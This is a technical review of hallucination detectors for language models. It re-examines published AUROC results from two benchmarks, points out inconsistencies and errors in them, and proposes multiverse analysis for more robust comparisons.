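A percentage fall is normally the change divided by the starting value, which gives 31.5%. Dividing by the final value can produce a fall of more than 100%, as it would for a drop from 0.95 to 0.45. The paper is inconsistent about which value it divides by. It gives the fall in eRank's mean AUROC for Llama, from 0.765 to 0.638, as 20.2% in one table and 16.7% in another.

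Dividing the drop in AUROC by the starting value still treats zero as the floor, but a detector that does no better than chance scores 0.5. Measured from 0.5, perplexity lost 76% of its apparent ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper's percentage therefore overstates the ordinary relative fall and understates the loss of useful performance. Reporting the two AUROCs and their difference of 0.268 avoids the problem.

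## What happened when published detectors were run again

Checking a detector's published AUROC requires running the original code on the same models and data. Writing new code from the paper's description tests whether the description is complete, and trying the method on new models and questions tests whether it works more widely. Most later tests combine new code with new conditions, so a low score could come from the method, the code or the conditions.

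Nobody seems to have published an exact repeat of the original experiments for semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT, EigenScore, HaloScope or contrast-consistent search. A few tests come close. Ciosek and colleagues corrected a clustering error in Farquhar and colleagues' code before running their own experiments, and Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt SAPLMA for a larger model, using the original six topics. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 benchmarks, OpenHalDet and PARALLAX, which rebuilt many detectors and ran them on newer models.

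### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

Li and colleagues released OpenHalDet in June 2026. They list the models and datasets in the original papers, which hardly overlap:

| Detector | Original models | Original data |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | GPT-3 | Wikipedia-style biographies |
| Semantic entropy | Llama, Falcon, Mistral | BioASQ, SQuAD, TriviaQA, SVAMP, NQ-Open |
| EigenScore | OPT, Llama | CoQA, SQuAD, NQ |
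| SAPLMA | OPT, Llama 2 | true and false statements on six topics |
| HaloScope | OPT, Llama 2 Chat | TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, CoQA, TyDiQA-GP |
| Contrast-consistent search | T5, GPT-J, DeBERTa and others | film reviews, news topics, reasoning questions |

For OpenHalDet, two Llama models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen3 models (8 and 14 billion) answered questions from 17 datasets. Every detector scored the same answers and was evaluated against the same GPT-4o-mini labels, and every sampling method used the same five extra answers. Li and colleagues split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the 17 datasets and includes two versions of SelfCheckGPT.

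| Detector | What it uses | Mean of four models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | activations | 0.755 | 0.733–0.784 |
| MIND | activations | 0.753 | 0.742–0.757 |
| PRISM | activations under a special prompt | 0.721 | 0.689–0.783 |
| Self-evaluation (P(True)) | the model's verdict on its answer | 0.698 | 0.672–0.718 |
| Perplexity | token probabilities | 0.682 | 0.648–0.732 |
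| Semantic entropy probe | activations | 0.682 | 0.622–0.778 |
| Length-normalised entropy | samples and their probabilities | 0.665 | 0.647–0.684 |
| SAR | samples weighted by similarity | 0.656 | 0.629–0.683 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | samples | 0.655 | 0.622–0.696 |
| SelfCheckGPT, embeddings | samples | 0.652 | 0.593–0.719 |
| Lexical Similarity | samples | 0.645 | 0.609–0.692 |
| EigenScore | activations of samples | 0.624 | 0.609–0.651 |
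| Verbalised confidence | the confidence the model states | 0.608 | 0.580–0.638 |
| Semantic entropy | samples and their probabilities | 0.599 | 0.584–0.621 |
| HaloScope | activations | 0.598 | 0.579–0.614 |
| ICR Probe | changes in activations between layers | 0.595 | 0.587–0.611 |
| Contrast-consistent search | activations for paired statements | 0.587 | 0.567–0.604 |

The top three detectors are all probes that Li and colleagues trained on correctness labels, separately for each dataset. Such a probe can learn which questions in a dataset the model tends to get wrong, which perplexity and the sampling methods can't do. Training on labels doesn't guarantee a good result, though, because Li and colleagues also trained ICR Probe on them and it didn't reach the top three.

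The results also vary with the task:

| Task | SAPLMA | MIND | Perplexity | SelfCheckGPT, entailment | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | HaloScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Summaries | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
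| Maths word problems | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Theorem questions | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Code | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Calls to software tools | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Multilingual multiple choice | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

No detector did well on summaries. On TriviaQA, SelfCheckGPT's entailment version, which needs no training, averaged 0.857, nearly matching the 0.866 of the best probe, SAPLMA.

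The probes also need enough labels. To measure the resources needed to run them, Li and colleagues repeated four of the tests with at most 100 examples per dataset. SAPLMA's mean AUROC fell to 0.583, from 0.725 with the same model and datasets in the main experiment. Each test set had about 20 answers, so chance may explain part of the drop. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that SAPLMA nearly reached its best performance on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled answers.

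### Familiar names, different methods

Some detectors in OpenHalDet, including the semantic entropy probe, differ from the published methods in ways that matter. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) designed the probe in *Semantic Entropy Probes* to avoid sampling several answers every time a user asks a question. They sampled ten answers to each training question, computed their semantic entropy and sorted the questions into high and low entropy. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the activations of a single answer. Training requires no correctness labels, and they report that the probe generalizes to new tasks better than one trained on correctness.

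Li and colleagues trained their version of the probe on correctness labels, as Kossen and colleagues did for their baseline, so its score of 0.682 is no evidence about semantic entropy as a training target. Li and colleagues also used the last available layer by default, whereas Kossen and colleagues collected activations from every layer to find out which ones work best.

Li and colleagues changed MIND in a similar way. The original method trains without correctness labels, but they used them because MIND's own way of generating labels didn't suit all their tasks. For PARALLAX, Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead trained MIND on labels derived from entropy and got AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.67. The gap between those results and OpenHalDet's 0.753 may reflect the labels more than anything else in the method.

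For EigenScore, Li and colleagues used the last available layer and averaged over tokens, while the original method uses the last token in the middle layer. They also drew five samples at temperature 1 instead of ten at 0.5.

Length-normalised entropy and perplexity have identical AUROCs on 13 of the 17 datasets for Qwen3-8B. This is because Li and colleagues' code scores the main answer by its average negative log-probability if the probabilities of the sampled answers are missing. That score ranks answers exactly as perplexity does, so the benchmark seems to have tested perplexity twice on those datasets.

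### Why semantic entropy did badly on maths

On maths problems, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.52 with the two Llama models. Lexical Similarity reached 0.75 and 0.69 using the same five samples, so the samples contained useful information.

Part of the problem may be how Li and colleagues weighted the samples. If sample $k$ has a total log-probability of $\ell_k$, its weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

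with no correction for length. The total log-probabilities of long solutions can easily differ by several units. Suppose five solutions reach five different answers and have log-probabilities of −20, −25, −30, −35 and −40. The first gets 99.3% of the weight, so the entropy is 0.04, as if the model were nearly certain. Counting each solution equally would give 1.61, the maximum for five samples.

This can't be the whole explanation. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the probabilities seem to have been missing for Qwen3-8B. The code counts all samples equally when probabilities are missing, but the AUROC was still only 0.55. The clustering may also have failed. Two step-by-step solutions can reach the same answer without either entailing the other, and if every solution forms its own cluster, every question gets the same entropy.

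Using five samples instead of ten probably matters less, since semantic entropy did well with five in Ciosek and colleagues' tests on question answering.

### Small test sets and a copied column

As suspected, OpenHalDet reversed some scores after looking at the labels. Li and colleagues explain in an appendix that they chose the direction of each score using the full test set. This inflates the AUROC of useless detectors most on small test sets. The code-writing dataset HumanEval had only 33 test answers for the smaller Llama model. The AUROCs are consistent with 10 answers in one class and 23 in the other, a split on which a useless detector would average about 0.59 after reversal. Across the seven datasets whose test sizes the paper gives, a useless detector would average at least 0.53. HaloScope and contrast-consistent search are therefore closer to chance than they appear from their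 AUROCs.

The HotpotQA test set for Qwen3-8B also seems to have been tiny. Every AUROC reported for it is a multiple of 1/128, which is consistent with 64 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, with ties counting half. That would mean at most 65 answers, whereas the smaller Llama model had 996. SAPLMA scored 0.953 on this set and MIND scored 0.578, although their averages over all datasets are almost equal.

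HaloScope's results appear to contain a copying error. The scores for the two Llama models are identical to two decimal places (in percent) on nine of the 17 datasets, including TriviaQA, which had nearly 2,000 test answers for the smaller model. Different models write different answers, so a coincidence is very unlikely. Sharon Li and Sean Du created HaloScope and also co-authored the benchmark, so deliberate neglect is an unlikely reason for HaloScope's low scores.

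### PARALLAX's results

Hussain and Kantarcioglu concluded that most established detectors perform near chance once the wording shortcut is controlled. On HaluBench with Llama 3.3 70B, SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.54 and INSIDE (their name for EigenScore) 0.50, while SAPLMA had 0.91. Across all twelve models, SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56 on HaluBench and SAPLMA 0.88.

Their figures disagree with one another in several places:

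| Result | In the text or one table | In another table |
|---|---|---|
| All methods on RAGTruth | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| MIND, HaloScope, ACT, semantic entropy probe and HalluShift on HaluBench | 0.49 to 0.62 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.62, 0.67 and 0.31 |
| DRIFT on MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| DRIFT on HaluBench | 0.915 | 0.804 |
| Perturbation probe on HaluEval | 0.54 | 0.97 |

The RAGTruth conflict matters most because Hussain and Kantarcioglu call that dataset an unsolved benchmark on which no method significantly beats chance. The 0.78 is the score of one of their own detectors, a probe that uses how much activations vary across ten samples, and the 0.39 is PRISM's. With 100 test answers, a score of 0.78 would be more than four standard errors above chance, so either that score or their conclusion is wrong.

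On HaluBench, the three scores of 0.67 are each about three standard errors above 0.5, given the size of the test set. These detectors are much weaker than SAPLMA there, but describing them as "near chance" overstates how weak they are.

A more basic concern is that Hussain and Kantarcioglu's reproducibility notes give a temperature of 0 for all generation. At that setting, a model's ten answers to a question would be practically identical, leaving INSIDE no disagreement to measure. The test couldn't have worked for any detector that relies on disagreement among samples, unless the notes are wrong and the model ran at some other, unknown temperature.

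### The same model in both benchmarks

Li and colleagues also ran their detectors on Llama 3.3 70B for seven datasets, two of which appear in PARALLAX. This allows a comparison with the model held constant:

| Detector | HaluEval, OpenHalDet | HaluEval, PARALLAX | TruthfulQA, OpenHalDet | TruthfulQA, PARALLAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| MIND | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
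| EigenScore | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity or log-probability | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| HaloScope | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Llama wrote the answers that the detectors scored in OpenHalDet, but in PARALLAX it read right and wrong answers that the datasets supplied. EigenScore ignores the supplied answers, as it did in Aiersilan's study, so it gives a question's right and wrong answers the same score. Its score on HaluEval would therefore be 0.50, as reported, even if the method worked perfectly. Its 0.59 on TruthfulQA is harder to explain, because the answers there also come in pairs.

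A similar objection applies to PARALLAX's other datasets, including RAGTruth, because Llama 3.3 didn't write those answers either. SelfCheckGPT at least compares the supplied answer with the samples.

SAPLMA's score of 0.54 on HaluEval in PARALLAX is suspicious for a different reason. Another probe in the same study scored 0.95 on the same prewritten answers. That probe averages the activations over the answer's tokens, while SAPLMA reads only the last token, but this difference seems too small to explain such a large gap.

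### Semantic entropy as a competitor's baseline

*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy and about 0.58 for approximations of SelfCheckGPT. The paper proposes a competing detector, a classifier trained on 31 measurements, including semantic entropy, which scores 0.812. All the answers came from one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. An answer counted as correct if its embedding had a similarity of at least 0.85 to a reference. Labels of this kind often disagree with human judgment.

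The seven pooled datasets have hallucination rates from 27% to 85%. Given their reported sizes and rates, a detector that knew only which dataset a question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.78. The classifier may have learned to use clues about which dataset a question came from, because it scored only 0.54 to 0.75 within single datasets. Rescaling the measurements within each dataset should have made the datasets harder to tell apart, but may not have removed every clue. Semantic entropy on its own wasn't trained, so it couldn't learn these clues. The classifier's lead of 0.22 over it is therefore a poor guide to how much the extra measurements help on any one kind of question.

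The baselines may also contain an error. Cluster entropy, a related measure, had an AUROC of 0.281. If its scores were reversed, its AUROC would be 0.719, higher than that of every other baseline in the comparison. Bera and colleagues don't explain why it did worse than chance.

*HalluScan* reports that semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, the reverse of the expected pattern, in a test of 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Self-consistency, which measures the overlap between the claims in five samples, scored 0.638.

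### Five detectors compared

The next table compares the original results with later ones. A dash means the original score is missing from the comparison. The PARALLAX column gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA, RAGTruth and HaluBench, in that order.

| Detector | Original result | OpenHalDet, mean | PARALLAX | Other later tests | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790, mean of 30 tests | 0.599 | not tested directly | 0.71–0.77 in *The Illusion of Progress*; 0.595 in BEACON (competitor's baseline) | five samples, another entailment model and many long answers in OpenHalDet; pooled datasets in BEACON |
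| EigenScore (INSIDE) | up to 0.056 above Lexical Similarity on CoQA | 0.624 | 0.59, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.66–0.75 in *The Illusion of Progress* | layer, token and samples in OpenHalDet; other writers' answers in PARALLAX |
| SelfCheckGPT | precision–recall area for sentences, so not comparable | 0.655 | 0.56, 0.54, 0.54 | 0.59–0.91 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet; about 0.58 in BEACON (competitor's baseline) | whole answers instead of sentences; 5 or 10 samples instead of 20 |
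| HaloScope | — | 0.598 | 0.51, 0.51, 0.67 | none | newer models; two different rebuilt versions |
| SAPLMA | — | 0.755 | 0.75, 0.46, 0.91 | 0.78 on the training benchmark and 0.68 on others in *TriLens* | model answers instead of simple statements in OpenHalDet; logistic regression in PARALLAX |

**Semantic entropy** still performs reasonably well on short factual questions. Even in OpenHalDet, it averaged 0.73 on TriviaQA, not far below the original average of 0.790. Its mean of 0.57 on TruthfulQA is expected because the method can't detect misconceptions that a model repeats consistently. The way Li and colleagues computed the entropy better explains the results on maths. PARALLAX includes only probes trained to predict semantic entropy, so its results don't show whether the method itself works.

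Changed conditions explain most of EigenScore's worst results. Its drop under GPT-4o-mini labels in *The Illusion of Progress* is stronger evidence against it, because in that test the model wrote its own answers and only the judge changed.

**SelfCheckGPT**'s results vary more with the task than with the research team. In OpenHalDet, it did well on trivia and poorly on theorem questions, with the same code and number of samples. Its low scores in PARALLAX are hard to interpret because the sampling temperature is not known.

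**SAPLMA** has the best record of the five, and it did well in both benchmarks even though they used different layers, tokens and classifiers. The main exception is RAGTruth, where it scored 0.46 in PARALLAX but 0.70 to 0.78 in OpenHalDet, which used answers the models wrote themselves. In both benchmarks, it was trained on labelled answers from the same dataset it was tested on, so these scores don't show how it would perform on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

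The evidence is most worrying for HaloScope. When Li and colleagues tested it on three of its original datasets, it averaged 0.57 on TriviaQA, 0.58 on CoQA and 0.59 on TruthfulQA. The original method learns from unlabelled answers by guessing which ones are hallucinations. In OpenHalDet, correctness labels even helped to choose the settings for that guess. SAPLMA reached 0.87 on TriviaQA with activations from the same default layer, so the activations contained the information and HaloScope's guessed labels did not capture it. The fault could lie in the method or in the rebuilt version, and the copied figures make it harder to tell. Running the original code on the original Llama 2 and OPT models, and then on one of the newer models, would show which it is.

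## How to report a detector across many defensible choices

OpenHalDet and PARALLAX reported AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.54 for SAPLMA on HaluEval with the same language model. The two teams made so many different choices that nobody can tell how much each choice contributed to the gap. If a single team had tested every combination of these choices, readers could compare results that differ in only one choice.

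No one seems to have published a full multiverse analysis of hallucination detectors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran most of their methods on only one model. *The Illusion of Progress* combines two judges, two models, three datasets and two prompts, but doesn't analyse the combinations as a set. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort existing benchmarks by where the answers come from, which errors the labels cover and how much text each label applies to. They conclude that scores from benchmarks that differ in these ways are hard to compare, but they don't run a multiverse analysis. The procedure below is therefore a proposal, adapted from methods in psychology, computational social science and research on algorithmic fairness.

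### The procedure

Suppose a team believes that EigenScore detects wrong answers better than semantic entropy.

1. **State the claim** precisely enough for a result to contradict it. An example is "On short factual questions, answered without documents by models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, EigenScore's AUROC is at least 0.02 higher."
2. **List the choices**, including those that software makes by default. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, suggest looking for choices that select data, choices that turn raw data into a measurement and choices that configure the statistics. For a detector, these would include the dataset, the correctness judge and the metric.
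3. **Exclude indefensible options** without looking at the detectors' AUROCs, and publish the reasons.
4. **Separate the choices that change the question**, and plan a separate summary for each question.
5. **Fix the list before seeing test results**, ideally in a public preregistration. The list should state whether a high score means a right or a wrong answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu did part of this when they fixed their probe settings before opening the test portions of RAGTruth and HaluBench.
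6. **Run every remaining combination** and record the ones that fail.
7. **Report every result**, and release the scores and labels of individual answers so that readers can add a judge or drop an option.

Settings that a user would normally tune on validation data, such as a probe's layer, are part of the detector and don't belong on the list of analyst choices.

### What it costs

A multiverse with hundreds of specifications doesn't need hundreds of experiments, because most specifications reuse the same answers. Suppose the team draws 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and settles on seven choices:

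| Choice | Options | What each further option requires |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 2 | new answers |
| Dataset | 3 | new answers |
| Prompt, with or without worked examples | 2 | new answers |
| Correctness judge | 3 | one judge call per tested answer |
| Clustering model for semantic entropy | 2 | new entailment checks |
| Samples per question, 5 or 10 | 2 | nothing, since five of the ten will do |
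| Refusals, excluded or counted as hallucinations | 2 | nothing, since the judges already mark refusals |

Multiplying the options gives 288 specifications. The last two choices change the question, so the team would report four groups of 72 specifications.

The first three choices give 12 combinations. Each question needs one answer to test and ten samples, so the models write 12 × 1,000 × 11 = 132,000 answers. The judges make 36,000 calls. Clustering ten samples takes at most 90 entailment checks (45 pairs, each in both directions). That is about 2.2 million in total, but a small model such as DeBERTa can do these in large batches.

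Running every specification from scratch would take about 2.4 million answers and 288,000 judge calls. An ordinary study of the same models and datasets, with one prompt and one judge, would need 66,000 answers and 6,000 judge calls. If specifications share answers and judge calls, the multiverse needs twice as many answers as the ordinary study and six times as many judge calls, which take little compute.

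The team could also save the activations, then test another layer without running the model again. For a model with 4,096 activations per layer, storing one vector for each of the 120,000 samples takes about 1 gigabyte per layer, or 31 gigabytes for all 32 layers. Similarly, Li and colleagues prepared one set of answers and activations for many detectors in OpenHalDet. Varying the temperature takes more computation, because a second value would require another 120,000 samples.

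### Twelve specifications from a published table

*The Illusion of Progress* contains enough results for a small specification curve. Its results without worked examples in the prompt cover two models, three datasets and two judges, which gives 12 specifications. The table below sorts them by EigenScore's AUROC minus semantic entropy's AUROC.

| EigenScore's lead | Judge | Model | Dataset | EigenScore | Semantic entropy |
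|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.098 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama | TriviaQA | 0.734 | 0.832 |
| −0.067 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama | SQuAD | 0.638 | 0.705 |
| −0.060 | GPT-4o-mini | Mistral | NQ-Open | 0.669 | 0.729 |
| −0.056 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama | NQ-Open | 0.686 | 0.742 |
| −0.055 | GPT-4o-mini | Mistral | TriviaQA | 0.652 | 0.707 |
| −0.053 | GPT-4o-mini | Mistral | SQuAD | 0.648 | 0.701 |
| −0.017 | ROUGE-L | Llama | TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.769 |
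| 0.013 | ROUGE-L | Llama | SQuAD | 0.720 | 0.707 |
| 0.019 | ROUGE-L | Mistral | SQuAD | 0.803 | 0.784 |
| 0.037 | ROUGE-L | Mistral | NQ-Open | 0.873 | 0.836 |
| 0.038 | ROUGE-L | Llama | NQ-Open | 0.816 | 0.778 |
| 0.049 | ROUGE-L | Mistral | TriviaQA | 0.775 | 0.726 |

Semantic entropy wins 7 of the 12 specifications, but the winner depends largely on the judge. With ROUGE labels, EigenScore wins five of six comparisons and leads by 0.023 on average over all six. With GPT-4o-mini labels, semantic entropy wins all six and leads by 0.065 on average. EigenScore's worst result under ROUGE is better than its best result under GPT-4o-mini.

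Under the proposed procedure, the ROUGE results would appear separately from the main set, because GPT-4o-mini agreed with people much better than ROUGE did. The main result would be that semantic entropy won all six specifications by 0.053 to 0.098 AUROC. Each dataset has between 3,610 and 4,150 questions, so these AUROCs have standard errors of about 0.01, and chance is unlikely to explain leads that large.

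### Summaries of the whole set

A few numbers can summarise a table that is too long to print. One is *rank stability*, the probability that two specifications, drawn at random without replacement, rank the detectors in the same order. With more than two detectors, a researcher can average it over all pairs.

| Summary | All 12 | ROUGE-L only | GPT-4o-mini only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore's median lead | −0.035 | 0.028 | −0.058 |
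| Range | −0.098 to 0.049 | −0.017 to 0.049 | −0.098 to −0.053 |
| Specifications EigenScore wins | 5 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Rank stability | 47% | 67% | 100% |

If one specification uses ROUGE and the other GPT-4o-mini, they agree on the order only 17% of the time.

To find out which choice matters most, a researcher can divide up the variance. Let $f(c,b)$ be the result when the choice of interest takes option $c$ and all the other choices take the combination $b$. Rewolinski and colleagues define two measures, which become shares when divided by the total variance:

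$$M = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_c\big(\mathrm{mean}_b\, f(c,b)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad T = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_b\big(\mathrm{Var}_c\, f(c,b)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

$M$ is the share of the variance that the choice explains on its own, and $T$ also includes its interactions with other choices. In the example, EigenScore's mean lead is 0.023 with ROUGE and −0.065 with GPT-4o-mini. The variance of those two means is 0.00194 and the total variance is 0.00229, so $M$ is 85%.

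| Choice | On its own ($M$) | With interactions ($T$) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 85% | 86% |
| Language model | 5% | 12% |
| Dataset | 3% | 11% |

The remaining 8% comes from interactions, mostly between model and dataset. The last column adds up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every choice it involves.

Many researchers instead fit a regression to the results and use its coefficients to measure each choice's importance. Rewolinski and colleagues use an invented multiverse of three choices to show how this can fail. Switching either of the first two choices raises or lowers accuracy by 5 points, depending on how the other is set, so the changes average out to zero. Switching the third always changes accuracy by 4 points in the same direction. A regression without interactions ranks the third choice highest and gives the first two no importance. The formulas above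 avoid this by using the actual results instead of a model's predictions.

A choice's share of the variance depends on which options the researchers included, and it doesn't measure the size of the choice's effect. If they drop ROUGE, only one judge remains, so the choice of judge explains none of the variance. And a choice could account for 85% of the variance in results that all lie within 0.005 of one another.

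### Why specifications are not independent samples

Treating 12 specifications as 12 experiments is a mistake. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, argue against a related one that earlier authors named the "illusion of probability". A graph of many estimates looks like a probability distribution, so readers assume that the most common estimate is the most likely to be true, when it may be common only because the researcher listed many similar options. Linde, Sun and Chan propose drawing the results as a tree that splits first on the most influential choice. For the 12 specifications, the first split would separate the two judges.

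The specifications also share data. The 12 results above come from only six sets of answers, each labelled twice. If the six GPT-4o-mini comparisons were independent coin tosses, one or the other detector would win all six about 3% of the time. If the team added a second language-model judge that agreed with the first on nearly every answer, semantic entropy would win 12 of 12 and the same calculation would give 0.05%, although the team would have learned almost nothing new.

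If the errors of any two results have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ results is only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.8$, 12 specifications are worth 1.22 independent results and 288 are worth 1.25.

To measure uncertainty, the team should resample the questions, recompute all the specifications each time and see how much the median varies. This accounts for the data that the specifications share. The team could also use a version of Simonsohn and colleagues' shuffling test. For each question, they would toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two detectors' ranks, and apply the swap in every specification that uses the question. They would then check how often the shuffled results favour one detector at least as strongly as the real results do. Neither method shows how the detectors would compare on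 a fourth dataset.

### Averaging over judges, and Elo ratings

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose two ways to combine results that cover part of the procedure. The first is to compute the detector's scores once, calculate an AUROC from the labels of each of $K$ judge runs, and average them:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k$$

The runs differ in the judge model, the prompt and the random sampling. Using four runs roughly halved the standard deviation of the estimate, as one would expect if the judges' errors were independent. Using more than about ten helped little.

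Averaging the AUROC over several judges makes it more stable but doesn't make the labels more accurate. When half the answers are wrong, a judge that mislabels 10% of all answers at random lowers a true AUROC of 0.80 to 0.74, and averaging over three such judges still gives 0.74. If the team takes a majority vote on each answer and the judges' errors are independent, only 2.8% of labels are wrong and the expected AUROC rises to 0.78. Neither method removes an error that all the judges share. Averaging is unsuitable when the judges differ in quality. In the 12-specification example, averaging over the two judges would give semantic entropy a lead of 0.021, which matches neither judge's results.

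Their other proposal borrows the Elo rating from chess. Each combination of model and dataset counts as a game, and the detector with the higher AUROC wins. If two detectors have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that A wins is

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Elo ratings can compare detectors that researchers tested on only partly overlapping tasks, which a plain average rank can't easily do. Ielanskyi and colleagues also calculate separate ratings for question answering, constrained writing and code, and find that no method is best at everything.

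Elo ratings ignore the size of each win, so a lead of 0.013 counts as much as one of 0.098. They can also hide that a single choice decides which detector wins. When all 12 specifications count as games, semantic entropy wins 7 and loses 5, which gives it a lead of about 58 points. With ROUGE alone, EigenScore leads by about 280 points. With GPT-4o-mini alone, semantic entropy never loses, so its lead has no finite value.

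### Precedents in other fields

Machine-learning researchers have used multiverse analysis to examine claims in their field. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) re-examines a comparison of optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, and finds that the ranking depends heavily on the learning rate.

The closest precedent for detectors is a fairness study, *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023), because it varies how a finished model is evaluated. The researchers used US census data to predict who has public health insurance, and varying nine design choices gave them 61,440 models. They scored each model by its equalized odds difference, which compares the rates of true and false positives across racial groups and runs from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1. They evaluated every model in 28 ways, varying how they grouped people, whether they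 left out some groups and which part of the population they tested on.

For 94.5% of the models, changing only the evaluation moved the score by at least 0.9, so a developer could present almost any of them as fair or unfair. But the 28 evaluations aren't interchangeable. Some cover only people in San Francisco or Los Angeles, and some leave out groups, a practice that Simson and colleagues strongly discourage. The score can also depend on the largest gap between any two groups. Because the smallest group makes up about 0.01% of the data, a handful of people can move that score close to 1. By the criteria proposed for detectors, many of these evaluations would belong in separate sets or be left out.

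Their study also shows that sampling can save computation. When they analysed a random 1% of the models, the estimated importance of the choices correlated at 0.996 with the estimates from the full set. The rankings of importance correlated at only 0.53, so a small sample is enough to identify the few choices that matter most but not to rank the minor ones correctly. According to *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023), multiverses typically contain thousands of specifications, so sampling can be worthwhile even when each one takes little computation.

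Linde, Sun and colleagues' text-classification study shows why failed runs belong in the report. They reanalysed a finding that politicians from left-leaning German parties use more language signalling communion (warmth and concern for others). Their 960 combinations varied the classification algorithm, its training data and settings, the sentence sample and the statistical model. Most estimates were in the same direction as the original, but most of the intervals included zero under one of the three ways of sampling sentences.

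One of the classifiers failed completely in 36 cases, and the language model Teuken left more than half of the texts unclassified in every specification that used it. The missing classifications were unevenly spread across parties, so leaving out the unclassified texts could bias the comparison between parties. A correctness judge that gives no usable verdict on some answers could bias an AUROC in the same way, for instance if it fails mainly on long answers.

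The 960 combinations omit DeepSeek-V3, the classifier used in the original study, because the team considered its results impossible to reproduce. The multiverse therefore tests whether other methods support the finding, but not how typical the published estimate is. The team also struggled to decide whether the algorithms were interchangeable. Some had scored better on a test set, but the team treated them all as interchangeable because a classifier with a higher overall score can still make errors that are related to party. Deciding whether correctness judges are interchangeable is difficult for the same reason.

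### AI agents as analysts

AI agents can now write and run analyses, which makes a multiverse less work to produce but also makes it easier to search for a favourable result. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents test one hypothesis on each of three datasets. They used four language models and five personas, ranging from one that considered the hypothesis implausible to one encouraged to search for support. An AI auditor judged 3,303 of the 4,946 runs valid. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most confirmation-seeking persona than with the sceptical one. Changing the persona or the model shifted the results even among runs that had passed the audit. An analysis can therefore look valid even if the analyst searched for a favourable result, and Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish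 their prompts along with a multiverse.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, assign tasks that could influence one another to separate agents. For each of ten published papers in business and economics, one agent listed possible analytic choices. A second agent judged every option valid, questionable or invalid before anyone had calculated an estimate. A third ran the selected combinations, and a fourth checked the code. Across the ten papers, the first agent listed 1,857 options, and the second rejected 281 and marked 624 as questionable. The final sets contained 1,755 specifications, and the median cost per paper was $56.

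The effect kept its original direction in 22% to 100% of specifications, depending on the paper and outcome. The share in which it also remained statistically significant was 0% to 78%. Gao and Xiao identify the decisive choices by comparing this second share across the options for each choice. They call the largest difference the *invalidation rate*. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of specifications with the published outcome measure and 2% with an alternative, so the invalidation rate was 56 percentage points. In the 12-specification example, the choice of judge has an invalidation rate of 83 percentage points for the conclusion "EigenScore wins".

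Agreement among agents can be misleading when it comes from copying. In a pilot study, Gao and Xiao had 150 agents analyse the same stock-market data. After the agents saw the five top-rated reports, the spread of their estimates fell by 80% to 99% within the groups that converged, mostly because they copied the reports' methods. Detector researchers who copy a ROUGE cut-off from earlier papers produce the same kind of agreement.

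The agents' code also needs checking. One of Gao and Xiao's agents mislabelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, and the reviewing agent caught it. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes agents that ran a 480-specification analysis of brain scans. After an automatic review missed an error, the developers added a check that each statistic and acceptance rule match the direction of the hypothesis. A similar check would stop anyone from reversing a detector's scores after seeing the labels.

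### Objections

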